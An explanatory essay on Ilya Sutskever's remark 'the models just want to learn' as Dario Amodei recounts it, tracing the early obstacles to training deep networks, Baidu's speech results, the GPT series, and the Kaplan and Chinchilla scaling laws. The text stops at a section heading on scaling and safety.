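# "The models just want to learn": Sutskever's remark and early belief in scaling

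## What Sutskever said, and how the remark is known

"The models just want to learn" is a remark about neural networks that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, attributes to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Amodei says Sutskever told him this around the time OpenAI began, when few researchers thought that making networks bigger would make them broadly capable. Amodei concluded from it that a network with good data, enough size and sound numerics will improve at almost any task. He has told the story in at least two interviews, and other writers have since used the sentence as a motto for the belief that AI advances mainly through scale.

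Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the current wave of work on neural networks. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and then founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Amodei trained as a biophysicist and came to AI in late 2014 to work on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. He later spent about five years at OpenAI, where he became vice president of research, and then left to co-found Anthropic.

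A neural network, or model, is a program whose behaviour comes from a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules a programmer writes. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* calls them "numerical knobs". The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters. To set their values, training gives a language model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A formula converts the probability of the actual next word into a number called the loss, which is large when that probability was small. An algorithm then calculates how to adjust each parameter to lower the loss slightly, makes the adjustments, and moves on to more text. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes.

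The scaling hypothesis is the claim that fairly simple learning methods produce broad abilities if model size, data and compute increase together. Amodei likens the three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out. Critics tend to define the hypothesis more strongly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), describes it as the idea that more data and more chips are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever a human mind can. Sutskever's remark is a weaker claim because it doesn't include an end point such as AGI.

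### Two tellings

The earlier telling dates from 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, asked Amodei how he had come to his views on scaling. Amodei began with his time at Baidu, where his job was to build the best speech recogniser he could, with plenty of data and chips. He tried simple changes, such as adding layers, training for longer, and using new data with fewer repeats. He saw very consistent patterns and assumed he had learned something about speech. Then, "just before OpenAI started", he met Sutskever, who told him, as one of the first things he said: "The models, they just want to learn. You have to understand this." Sutskever then repeated the first part. Amodei compared the remark to a Zen koan, a short, puzzling saying that Buddhist teachers use to prompt insight. The remark persuaded him that his speech result was one case of a much broader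 pattern.

Amodei told the story again in November 2024. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* gives a different date, "around 2016 or 2017", and has Sutskever begin by saying that the thing one needs to understand about the models is that "they just want to learn". The repetition and the comparison to a koan are still there, although the transcript has "then cones". The 2023 transcript also has errors, such as "immune feedback" for "human feedback". The exact wording in both transcripts therefore depends on Amodei's memory and on how accurately his words were transcribed.

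OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, so the two dates are a year or two apart. The earlier one seems more likely because Amodei ties it to an event, a first meeting, rather than to a range of years. In the 2024 version, he may be dating when he came to believe in the scaling hypothesis, or confirmed his belief, more than the conversation with Sutskever that he credits for it. Sutskever may also have made the remark more than once, since the two men worked together for years. Nothing settles the date, which somewhat affects how impressive the remark is. In 2015 nobody had yet published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the remark would have been a bet based on results from speech and images. By 2017 Amodei had seen the same pattern in many more tasks, so the remark would have been closer to a summary of those results.

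Sutskever is not known to have confirmed the remark. Its only source is Amodei, who recounted it on Patel's podcast some six to eight years after the event. Amodei's two tellings are not independent evidence, but the core sentence is the same in both, and he had no obvious reason to credit someone who, in 2023, was chief scientist at a competitor.

Retellings also tend to combine several people's words. On the available evidence, Sutskever contributed only the sentence about wanting to learn and the instruction to understand it. "You get the obstacles out of their way" is Amodei's own explanation from 2023. Fridman offered "Get out of their way" as a paraphrase, which Amodei accepted, adding that researchers should not impose their own ideas about how models should learn. Amodei saw the same idea in the pseudonymous writer Gwern's essay on the scaling hypothesis and in Rich Sutton's essay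 "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods given more computing power eventually outperform methods built on human expertise.

### What the remark claims

Sutskever's sentence is too short to test, but Amodei's gloss makes it more specific by adding conditions. The data must be good, meaning that there are enough examples containing the pattern the model is supposed to learn. The model must have "enough space to operate in", which most naturally means enough parameters. Nobody should "condition them badly numerically", because a badly conditioned training problem responds so unevenly to changes in different directions that learning becomes slow or unstable. In 2024 Amodei also spoke of pointing the models in the right way, which amounts to choosing a loss that accurately represents the task.

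The claim is roughly that training will improve a network at almost any task with a measurable loss, and that the network will keep improving as size, data and compute increase, without a method designed for that task. This assumes good data, enough parameters and sound numerics. A task that met all these conditions, but on which larger networks stalled well short of what the data allowed, would be evidence against the claim.

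The word "obstacle" is a problem because anyone who can name a new one after each failure can never lose the argument. Many people took robotics as a counterexample to scaling, for example. Amodei told Patel that robot data are hard to get, and that the usual pattern held in the data he had. The first point would excuse any failure, but the second is evidence because the pattern might have been absent.

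He also said beforehand how he would explain a general stall. Developers might run out of data or compute. The architecture might be wrong, as with older recurrent networks, which cannot use text from as far back as transformers can. Or next-word prediction might be a poor loss, because it gives most weight to common, superficial features of text and too little to the rare words that matter most in programming, for example. He thought all of these unlikely, but a critic who wants to refute the claim has to rule out each one separately.

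Amodei did not extend the slogan's claim to values. He told Patel that training on text teaches a model what tends to come next but leaves open what the model should do or care about, so he did not expect alignment (roughly, a model acting as people intend) to come with scale.

### What "want" can mean

Read literally, the sentence attributes a desire to software. Neither interview suggests that Amodei means this, and ordinary training gives the idea little support. The training algorithm calculates changes to the model's parameters and applies them, and the parameters stay fixed when engineers switch it off. The model does not look for data or adjust itself. If anything in this process strives for lower loss, it is the algorithm or the people who wrote it.

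A more modest reading treats "want" as shorthand, as in "water wants to run downhill". On this reading, the remark means that training reliably lowers loss, over many tasks and many kinds of network. This is an empirical claim, and Amodei told Patel that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why improvement is so smooth. It is also narrower than it sounds, because loss can fall without the model gaining a new skill. The loss on a single word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Amodei described how, as models learn to add, the probability of the correct answer climbs from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 long before the model gets the sum right. The loss falls steadily from 13.8 to 11.5 to 6.9, but a test that only marks answers right or wrong would give a score of zero throughout. He compared this to the weather, where one can predict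 averages but not a particular day.

"Want" can also be read as a tool for prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it can be useful to treat a thing as if it had beliefs and desires when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and he called this the intentional stance. A chess player facing a computer does better by supposing that it "wants" to save its queen than by tracing its code. Applied to networks, this reading implies that a researcher whose model is failing should look for whatever is blocking it before inventing a cleverer method or giving up on the task. Amodei seems to have used the remark this way. He told Fridman that from then on he pictured models that, given the right aim, will solve the problem, whatever it is.

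The usual objection to describing models in human terms is that the terms imply more than the speaker can support. A person who wants to learn chooses what to study, keeps going after the lessons end, and cares about the subject as well as the grade. A listener may assume all of this about a network, but none of it follows from the fact that training lowers loss. Training will lower the loss through a shortcut as readily as through anything that deserves to be called understanding.

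The reply is that people can say "want" without believing that models have desires, as long as the word leads to correct predictions. This seems right, and it covers Amodei's use, since one can check whether removing an obstacle leads to improvement. But it justifies the word only for the predictions that succeed. "They want to learn" doesn't help predict which skill will appear when, and it misleads anyone who concludes that a model will care about the point of a lesson.

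### How the quotation spread

The remark reached a much wider public through Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. He says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In June 2024 he launched an investment fund and published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the coming of AGI. Its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, uses the remark as its epigraph, credited "circa 2015, via Dario Amodei". The wording matches the 2023 transcript, and the chapter quotes the same interview on the supply of data, so Aschenbrenner almost certainly took the remark from there. If so, his "circa 2015" is just an interpretation of "just before OpenAI started" and adds no evidence about the date.

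The phrase appears twice more in the chapter, each time in support of a forecast. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He based this on a count of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's raw training compute grew about 3,000 to 10,000 times, and better algorithms were worth another 10 to 100 times. He compared the resulting progress to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. For the four years after GPT-4, his best guess was a further factor of 100,000 and another jump in ability of the same size. The trends he cites, about half an order of magnitude a year each for compute and algorithms, give only a factor of 10,000 over four years. The extra factor of ten needs a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more. He considered that plausible,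 and a cluster costing tens of billions very likely.

Aschenbrenner's forecast also included a third part, besides compute and algorithms, which he named "unhobbling". He meant fixing the obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default, so that people can use abilities the models already have. A model does far better on hard maths problems if it can write out its steps instead of answering immediately, and he put that gain at more than a tenfold increase in compute. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, made a small model as popular with human raters as one over 100 times larger. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench test, and 14 to 23% inside a program that let it work as an agent, planning and acting over many steps.

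Aschenbrenner's hobbles resemble Amodei's obstacles. Both men treat ability as the default and failure as the result of interference, but an obstacle in Amodei's sense keeps a network from learning, while a hobble mostly keeps a trained model from using what it has learned. Amodei used the new term himself in the 2024 conversation in which he retold the Sutskever story, telling Fridman that RLHF "unhobbles the models in some ways" and crediting the word to "Leopold's essay". Unhobbling fits a little awkwardly under that epigraph, however, because people had to invent each of these techniques, which takes much more than getting out of the way, and Aschenbrenner suspected that algorithmic progress of all kinds, including unhobbling, accounted for most of the gains.

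He acknowledged that the error bars were large and that the biggest risk was a shortage of data, which would mean a failure of the first of Amodei's conditions. Critics also questioned his yardstick. In August 2024, Lawfare listed the comparison of GPT-4 with a bright high-school student as the first of the essay's leaps of faith.

The forecast has a year left to run, and the part about agents has largely come true. In mid-2024, Situational Awareness listed the remaining limits on models, including that they could not use a computer and mostly did not think before answering. That November, Amodei told Fridman that developers had added computer use and that some models now stopped to reason, and he said Anthropic's newest model scored about 50% on SWE-bench. Transformer reports that current models can carry out many long and complicated tasks, though not all, without human oversight, and it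 found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Aschenbrenner considered the automation of AI research the most important step because he expected everything after it to speed up. Researchers still disagree about how close that step is, as Patel's guests did in September in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

By then the sentence was also being quoted without attribution. *The Scaling Era*, a book of interviews by Patel and Gavin Leech that Stripe Press published in March 2025, quotes it in a passage that also appeared as *Will LLMs lead to an artificial general intelligence?* (2025). According to the passage, some of the people who build large language models talk about them in metaphysical terms, as creating God, "or in uncanny terms: 'They just want to learn.'" The passage omits the speaker, the date and the conditions, and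 "they" now refers to large language models, which did not exist in 2015.

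## Before 2017: the obstacles that kept networks from learning

Amodei takes the remark to mean that when a network fails to learn, something is blocking it. Around 2010, most researchers instead concluded from such failures that the standard training method, gradient descent, did not work on deep networks, which pass their input through many layers of calculation in turn. Gradient descent makes small adjustments to the network by following the slope of the loss (the gradient) downhill. Backpropagation calculates the slopes, working backwards from the output one layer at a time.

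The doubts were reasonable. At the time, neural networks were not the best method for "pretty much anything", as Sutskever later recalled in *Ilya Sutskever*, a pre-pandemic interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Andrew Ng, who later led the Baidu group that Amodei joined, writes in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* (2024) that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in the field, advised him to invent algorithms rather than bet on scale. Ng pursued scale anyway because small experiments at Stanford showed that several kinds of model improved as they grew.

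From 2006, many researchers who wanted deep networks used a workaround: they trained a network one layer at a time and adjusted the whole only at the end. In 2010 James Martens, at the University of Toronto, trained a ten-layer network all at once from random starting values. He used an elaborate algorithm called Hessian-free optimisation, which takes account of how the slopes change. Sutskever, who was working with him, told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that this result convinced him that training a very large, deep network on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed".

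Sutskever already had an argument that ten layers would be enough for vision. A neuron in the brain fires at most about 100 times a second, and a person can recognise an object in a tenth of a second, so the brain must do it in about ten consecutive steps. A ten-layer network also takes ten steps, so some setting of its parameters should let it recognise the object too. In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, in January 2015, he acknowledged that real neurons may be much more powerful than artificial ones. The argument also doesn't show whether training can find the right setting, though Martens's network suggested that it could.

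### Vanishing and exploding signals

Each layer of a network multiplies the signal passing through it, and backpropagation multiplies the gradients again on the way back. If each layer multiplies by 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal remains after 100 layers, and the earliest layers get almost no information about how to change. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000 times, and a single training step can move the parameters far from any useful value.

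The factor by which each layer scales the signal depends largely on the network's random starting weights. For years researchers made these weights small. This does little harm in a shallow network, since three layers at 0.9 still pass on 73% of the signal, but a deep network loses most of it. A 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, lists this choice of starting weights among the reasons for the early failures, along with computers thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small.

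Sutskever called the mistake embarrassing in his 2015 post. He advised anyone whose network learned nothing to keep trying different starting values, because "we know that neural networks learn once the conditions are set". This is the closest thing in his own writing to the remark Amodei remembers, and it dates from the year OpenAI began. It doesn't prove that the conversation took place, but it makes Amodei's account more believable.

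### Bad conditioning and momentum

Training can also be slow even when the signals get through. Suppose a loss has two parameters and equals ½(x² + 1,000y²), so its lowest point is at zero. Its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 1 in the x direction and 1,000 in the y direction, so the loss is shaped like a valley with steep walls and a nearly flat floor. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 minus the step size, and y by 1 minus 1,000 times the step size. With a step size of 3/1,000, y doubles in size and changes sign at every step, so training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the step size for both parameters, which makes progress along x slow.

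A step size of 1/1,000 removes the error in y in one step but leaves 99.9% of the error in x. Cutting the x error a thousandfold then takes about 6,900 steps. Anyone watching the loss would see it drop sharply and then almost stop falling, and could easily mistake this for the limit of what the network can learn.

Momentum reduces the number of training steps. At each step, the algorithm moves with a velocity equal to a fixed fraction of the previous velocity plus the new downhill push. Pushes along the valley floor all point the same way and accumulate, while pushes across the valley tend to reverse and cancel. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, cite Boris Polyak's 1964 result that well-chosen momentum needs √R times fewer steps, where R is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Here R is 1,000, so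 training needs about 32 times fewer steps, or roughly 220. The fraction of velocity to keep is about 0.94, which lets steady pushes build up to about 16 times their original size.

The 2013 experiments tested whether good starting values and momentum could replace Martens's elaborate method on two kinds of network that people had thought gradient descent could hardly train. Autoencoders with 7 to 11 layers had to reproduce an image after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, had to solve artificial tasks that depended on information from many steps earlier. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, so training it on a sequence of 100 steps poses much the same problem as training a network with 100 layers.

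In the autoencoders, the team connected each unit to only 15 units in the layer before, so that its total input would not depend on the size of that layer. They raised the momentum fraction gradually, to as much as 0.999. On images of faces, the error was 36.4 without momentum and 7.7 with it. Martens had published a figure of 12.0, although he had also penalised large weights. An improved version of his method reached 7.5. Starting values mattered even more than momentum on images of simple curves, where halving the initial weights raised the final error from 0.074 to 16 and removing momentum raised it only to 0.48.

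For the recurrent networks, the team set the initial weights to multiply the memory by about 1.1 at each step. Over 100 steps, the memory would grow about 14,000-fold if the units did not flatten large signals. On an addition task with sequences of length 80, the share of wrong answers fell from 39% without momentum to 0.025% with the best momentum setting. On a task that required remembering five bits over 200 steps, the error only halved. Martens's method still did slightly better on these tasks but was considerably more complicated.

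The autoencoder figures are errors on the training data, so they are evidence that the networks could learn, but little evidence of how well they generalised. Sutskever was relying on large datasets for generalisation.

### What size and data then bought

AlexNet had already tested this in 2012. Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had expected backpropagation to work and doubted only whether there was enough compute. Alex Krizhevsky removed that doubt by writing very fast code for graphics processors (GPUs). *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes a network with 60 million parameters that learned to sort 1.2 million images into 1,000 classes. On test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, the network's five best guesses omitted the correct class 17.0% of the time. A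 variant won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3% on the same measure, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Nobody could fully explain why AlexNet succeeded, and the theory Sutskever offered didn't apply to it. In his 2015 post he argued that a network trained on more than about 32 examples per parameter won't overfit much, meaning it won't do far better on its training data than on new data. AlexNet would have needed nearly two billion images to reach that threshold, more than it had. He later called the theory "very incomplete", since networks can generalise with fewer examples than parameters.

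Translation was a less obvious case, because sentences vary in length and word order. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2014), Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used one recurrent network to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and another to turn the numbers into French. Five such systems, with 384 million parameters each, together scored 34.81 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a conventional system built on a table of phrases scored 33.30. The margin was small and took five systems to achieve, but the networks had very little built-in knowledge of language. According to the abstract in NIPS's *Oral Session 4*, reversing the order of the English input words helped markedly, because it put related words closer together and made training easier.

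Sutskever presented this work on 9 December 2014, and people often quote the talk for a much bolder claim. *Radical Reads*, the newsletter of the investment firm Radical Ventures, reports the claim as "success is guaranteed" for a very big network with a very big dataset. In *Success is the only possible outcome*, a set of Toronto course slides that they credit to Sutskever, Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) apply the same phrase to supervised learning, in which people label every example with the right answer. They require a large enough network, enough labelled data and enough money for GPUs.

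The phrase "large enough" makes that claim hard to disprove, since any failure could mean that the network was too small. A month after the talk, Sutskever wrote more cautiously that nobody can predict whether a deep network will solve a given problem, although success on a similar problem is a good sign. He also called learning without labels "completely mysterious". Today's language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so his guarantee did not obviously extend to them.

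### Amodei's evidence from speech

Amodei joined Baidu around the time of that talk. The simple experiments he later described to Patel fed into a large project, which *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described that December. (His name comes first because the authors are listed alphabetically.) The system turned audio directly into text, without the hand-built pronunciation models that were then standard. The team trained it on 11,940 hours of English and 9,400 hours of Mandarin, using networks of up to 11 layers, and cut the English error rate by up to 43% compared with their previous system.

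Amodei has said he didn't measure things precisely then, but the team did measure the effect of data. Each tenfold increase in training audio cut the word error rate, the share of words the system gets wrong, by about 40%. This is roughly a power law, in which error is proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed power, here about −0.22. At that rate, halving the error takes about 23 times as much audio.

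Depth also helped, and it helped more with batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit so that they have a stable average and spread over a batch of examples. The team compared networks with and without it, keeping the number of parameters at 38 million.

| Recurrent layers | Word error rate without batch normalisation | Word error rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.55% | 14.40% |
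| 3 | 11.61% | 10.56% |
| 5 | 10.77% | 9.78% |
| 7 | 10.83% | 9.52% |

Without the fix, networks with seven recurrent layers did no better than those with five, and a researcher might have concluded that depth had stopped helping. The error was slightly lower at seven layers with the fix, but a difference that small could be chance, and the error on the training data did not fall between five layers and seven even with the fix. Still, the fix lowered the training error by 11 to 13% in every network with three or more recurrent layers, which suggests that the problem was in training rather than overfitting. Amodei may have had cases like this in mind when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that models had sometimes seemed to level off until researchers found "the right unblocker".

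A more complex type of recurrent network did get worse between five and seven layers, even with batch normalisation. The team thought each layer had become too thin because the number of parameters was fixed. This is plausible and fits Amodei's condition about space, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

Amodei could not tell from any of this whether the pattern was general. Sound might have an unusually regular structure, or recurrent networks might happen to suit it. The Mandarin results showed that the pattern was not limited to English, but both languages were still speech. More audio would have made the speech curve more precise, but answering the question required testing other tasks. Sutskever had worked on images, translation and artificial memory problems, so his remark drew on experience that Amodei lacked.

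Systematic evidence came in 2017, when Baidu researchers reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that error fell as a power law of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponent varied by task, usually between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times as much data cut the error by 15% to 55%. Existing theory did not explain these values.

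### Did the networks learn by themselves?

"Get the obstacles out of their way" describes decades of work, though it makes the researcher's part sound easy. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a report on an early talk by Sutskever, notes that ten layers worked well in practice, with little theory to explain why. Batch normalisation appeared only in 2015, and the Baidu team tried two ways of extending it to recurrent networks before a third worked. The technique could determine whether a network learned at all. Without it, a version of the image network Inception-V3 did no better than guessing on 26% of its random starts.

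Residual connections, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in late 2015, are an even clearer case. They add a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. A layer that has learned nothing useful can pass the signal on almost unchanged, which keeps the factor in the earlier example close to 1. In January 2015 Sutskever put the best image networks at 20 to 25 layers, and by the end of the year the Microsoft team had trained one with 152.

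The objection is right that networks did not learn by themselves, and calling these inventions the removal of obstacles makes them sound more obvious than they were. But the inventions were general. Batch normalisation and residual connections contain no knowledge of speech or images. Sutskever said on the podcast that a better way of training vision networks usually helps with language too. His remark would have been wrong if every new task had needed its own theory, but researchers mostly needed a shared set of numerical techniques.

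Built-in knowledge still helped networks in 2015, but it helped less as the networks improved. The speech recognition system Deep Speech 2 used layers suited to the structure of sound and a separate table of word sequences drawn from 250 million lines of text. The table cut the English error rate by 48% for a small network but by only 36% for a deeper one, apparently because the deeper network had learned more of the language itself.

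Sutskever also reported an obstacle he could not remove. He trained networks on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They learned it for strings of 25 and 29 bits but never for 31. Bad data was not the problem, because anyone can generate unlimited, perfectly labelled examples. His explanation was that networks start with the easiest patterns and build up to harder ones, and parity has no easy patterns, because changing any single bit reverses the answer. If he was right, Amodei's list needs another condition, that the data must contain easy patterns the network can learn first. Sutskever wondered whether larger initial weights would have helped.

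## 2017 to 2022: from the remark to scaling laws at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, Amodei wrote down his view of scaling in an internal memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in it that clever new methods matter little and only a few things matter a lot. He described the memo to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and thought he had listed seven such things. The table compares them with the conditions he attached to Sutskever's remark in 2023 and 2024.

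| Factor in the memo | Condition in Amodei's account of the remark |
|---|---|
| 1. Raw compute | None stated |
| 2. Quantity of data | Good data |
| 3. Quality and breadth of data | Good data |
| 4. Length of training | None stated |
| 5. An objective that can keep scaling | Pointing the models in the right way |
| 6 and 7. Normalisation and conditioning | No bad numerical conditioning |

An objective is the quantity that training improves, such as next-word loss or, in reinforcement learning, a reward for reaching a goal. The list has no entry for "enough space to operate in" because Amodei did not name model size. But training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data processed, so more compute means a larger model unless all the extra compute is used to process more data.

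The close overlap is weak evidence that the memo grew out of the remark. Amodei explained the remark in 2023, at least five years after writing the memo, and he may have interpreted the remark in light of the memo's list. The memo was also more radical than the remark, since someone can believe that networks want to learn and still think that the field needs new ideas.

The memo's date is uncertain too. Amodei places it in 2017 and says GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, "had just come out", but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have meant internal results, since he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he first saw GPT-1's results in 2017. Otherwise, the memo dates from 2018. It doesn't seem to be public, so his memory is the only source for its date and contents.

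Amodei considers the memo's hypothesis basically the same as that of "The Bitter Lesson", which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published in March 2019. Sutton drew on 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech and vision. The general methods he favours include search as well as learning. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Its win supports the first item on Amodei's list, but has little to do with Sutskever's remark that models want to learn.

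Gwern's essay "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020) is closer to the remark. Gwern argued that a big enough network, trained on enough varied data, will develop general abilities because they are the easiest way to do well on many different problems. Neither Sutskever's sentence nor the memo (as Amodei recalls it) gives such a reason for the pattern. However, Gwern wrote the essay in response to GPT-3, so it explains that result rather than predicting it.

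### GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-1 was a test of whether a model could learn something useful from unlabelled text. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next word in over 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it a little further on labelled examples of each task they wanted it to do. Fine-tuning added parameters only for an output layer and a few markers that separated pieces of text.

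The model beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks, many of which came from systems designed for a single task. It scored 86.5% on choosing the right ending for a short story, compared with the previous best of 77.6%. It did worse than an older system on a test of logical inference that had only about 2,500 examples. Sutskever was one of the paper's four authors. The result greatly impressed Amodei, who was not an author, and he told Patel in 2023 that a good language model seemed to be "sort of halfway to everywhere".

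For GPT-2, the team increased the number of parameters and the amount of data more than tenfold. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. This time the team did not fine-tune the model. On a test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions, though much less well than specialised systems, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

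Amodei, a co-author of the announcement, gives much of the credit to the variety of the data. He told Patel in 2026 that models trained on a narrow range of text had not generalised well, but that those trained on a broad sample of the internet did. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. Model size and data variety both increased from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so comparing the two can't separate their effects. But OpenAI also trained smaller versions of GPT-2 and found that the larger ones wrote coherent text more easily.

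GPT-3, in 2020, was over 100 times larger again, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). Its main novelty was few-shot learning. A user could put a few examples of a task in the prompt, and the model would often do the next one without changing its parameters. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen counted as large-scale. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Sutskever and OpenAI's other leaders backed him.

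### The scaling laws

By then Amodei had more than an intuition to show the doubters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project", and the team thanked Sutskever for discussions and feedback. They found that loss follows a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two are not holding it back:

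- for N parameters, loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- for D tokens of data, loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- for compute C, spent on a model of the best size, loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here N excludes the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The unit of C is the petaflop/s-day, which is one day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

If a model grows from 100 million to a billion parameters, with ample data and compute, the first formula gives a drop in loss from 2.83 to 2.38. The ratio is 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about 16%. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 1 in 17 to 1 in 11. Ten times the data would lower the loss by 20%, and ten times the compute by 11%.

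The returns diminish quickly. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or a million times as much compute. The laws made the results of spending predictable, but large improvements were still expensive.

The scaling laws also supported the memo's claim that cleverness matters little, at least within the transformer design. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. But the laws are fits to data, and without a theory to explain them, nobody can work out in advance where the pattern will end. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reported that researchers still lacked such a theory.

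Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas would eventually break down. They recommended spending most new compute on larger models and increasing the data only slowly. With enough compute, their compute formula would predict a lower loss than their data formula allowed for so little text. They estimated that the two formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

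### Chinchilla's correction

The recommendation turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters each. They fitted the results with a formula that includes a floor:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Compute is about 6 × N × D, and α and β are nearly equal, so N and D should increase at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model and the data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data.

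Much of the disagreement came from how Kaplan's team handled the size of training steps, which usually shrinks as a run nears its end. The team used the same schedule of step sizes for every model and also relied on losses from partway through a run, before the smallest steps. Those losses are higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended at that point, which distorted the comparison between short and long training. Many of their models were also very small.

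DeepMind tested the new rule by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more data with the same compute it had used for its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other teams have since confirmed that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, although one found that better data reduces the number of tokens needed per parameter.

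Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 on fewer than two. DeepMind estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed at least 12 times more text than GPT-3 got. The models of 2020 and 2021 kept improving smoothly, so their results gave no sign that they were short of data. Amodei's conditions include good data and enough space but no ratio between them, and the people who believed most strongly in scaling got the ratio wrong. Their general claim held up, since correcting the ratio produced a better model, but their intuition didn't help them find the shortage.

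### What the loss leaves out

The scaling laws describe a model's loss, but people care about what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, much as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions produced it.

GPT-3's arithmetic, for example, improved sharply with size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues, reported that a version with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions right and fewer than 10% of three-digit ones. The full model got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. Kaplan's first formula predicts only about 18% lower loss from that increase in size. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that while he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, it was very hard to predict when a model would learn arithmetic or coding.

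A model that is better overall can still be worse at particular things. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in 4 of the 57 exam subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Amodei also failed to predict what larger models would be able to do, even though he believed in scaling. When he first saw GPT-3, he thought it had grasped the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than making it larger. He told Patel that he had not been "prescient" and that plain scaling had further to go than he had thought.

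### Scaling and safety at Anthropic

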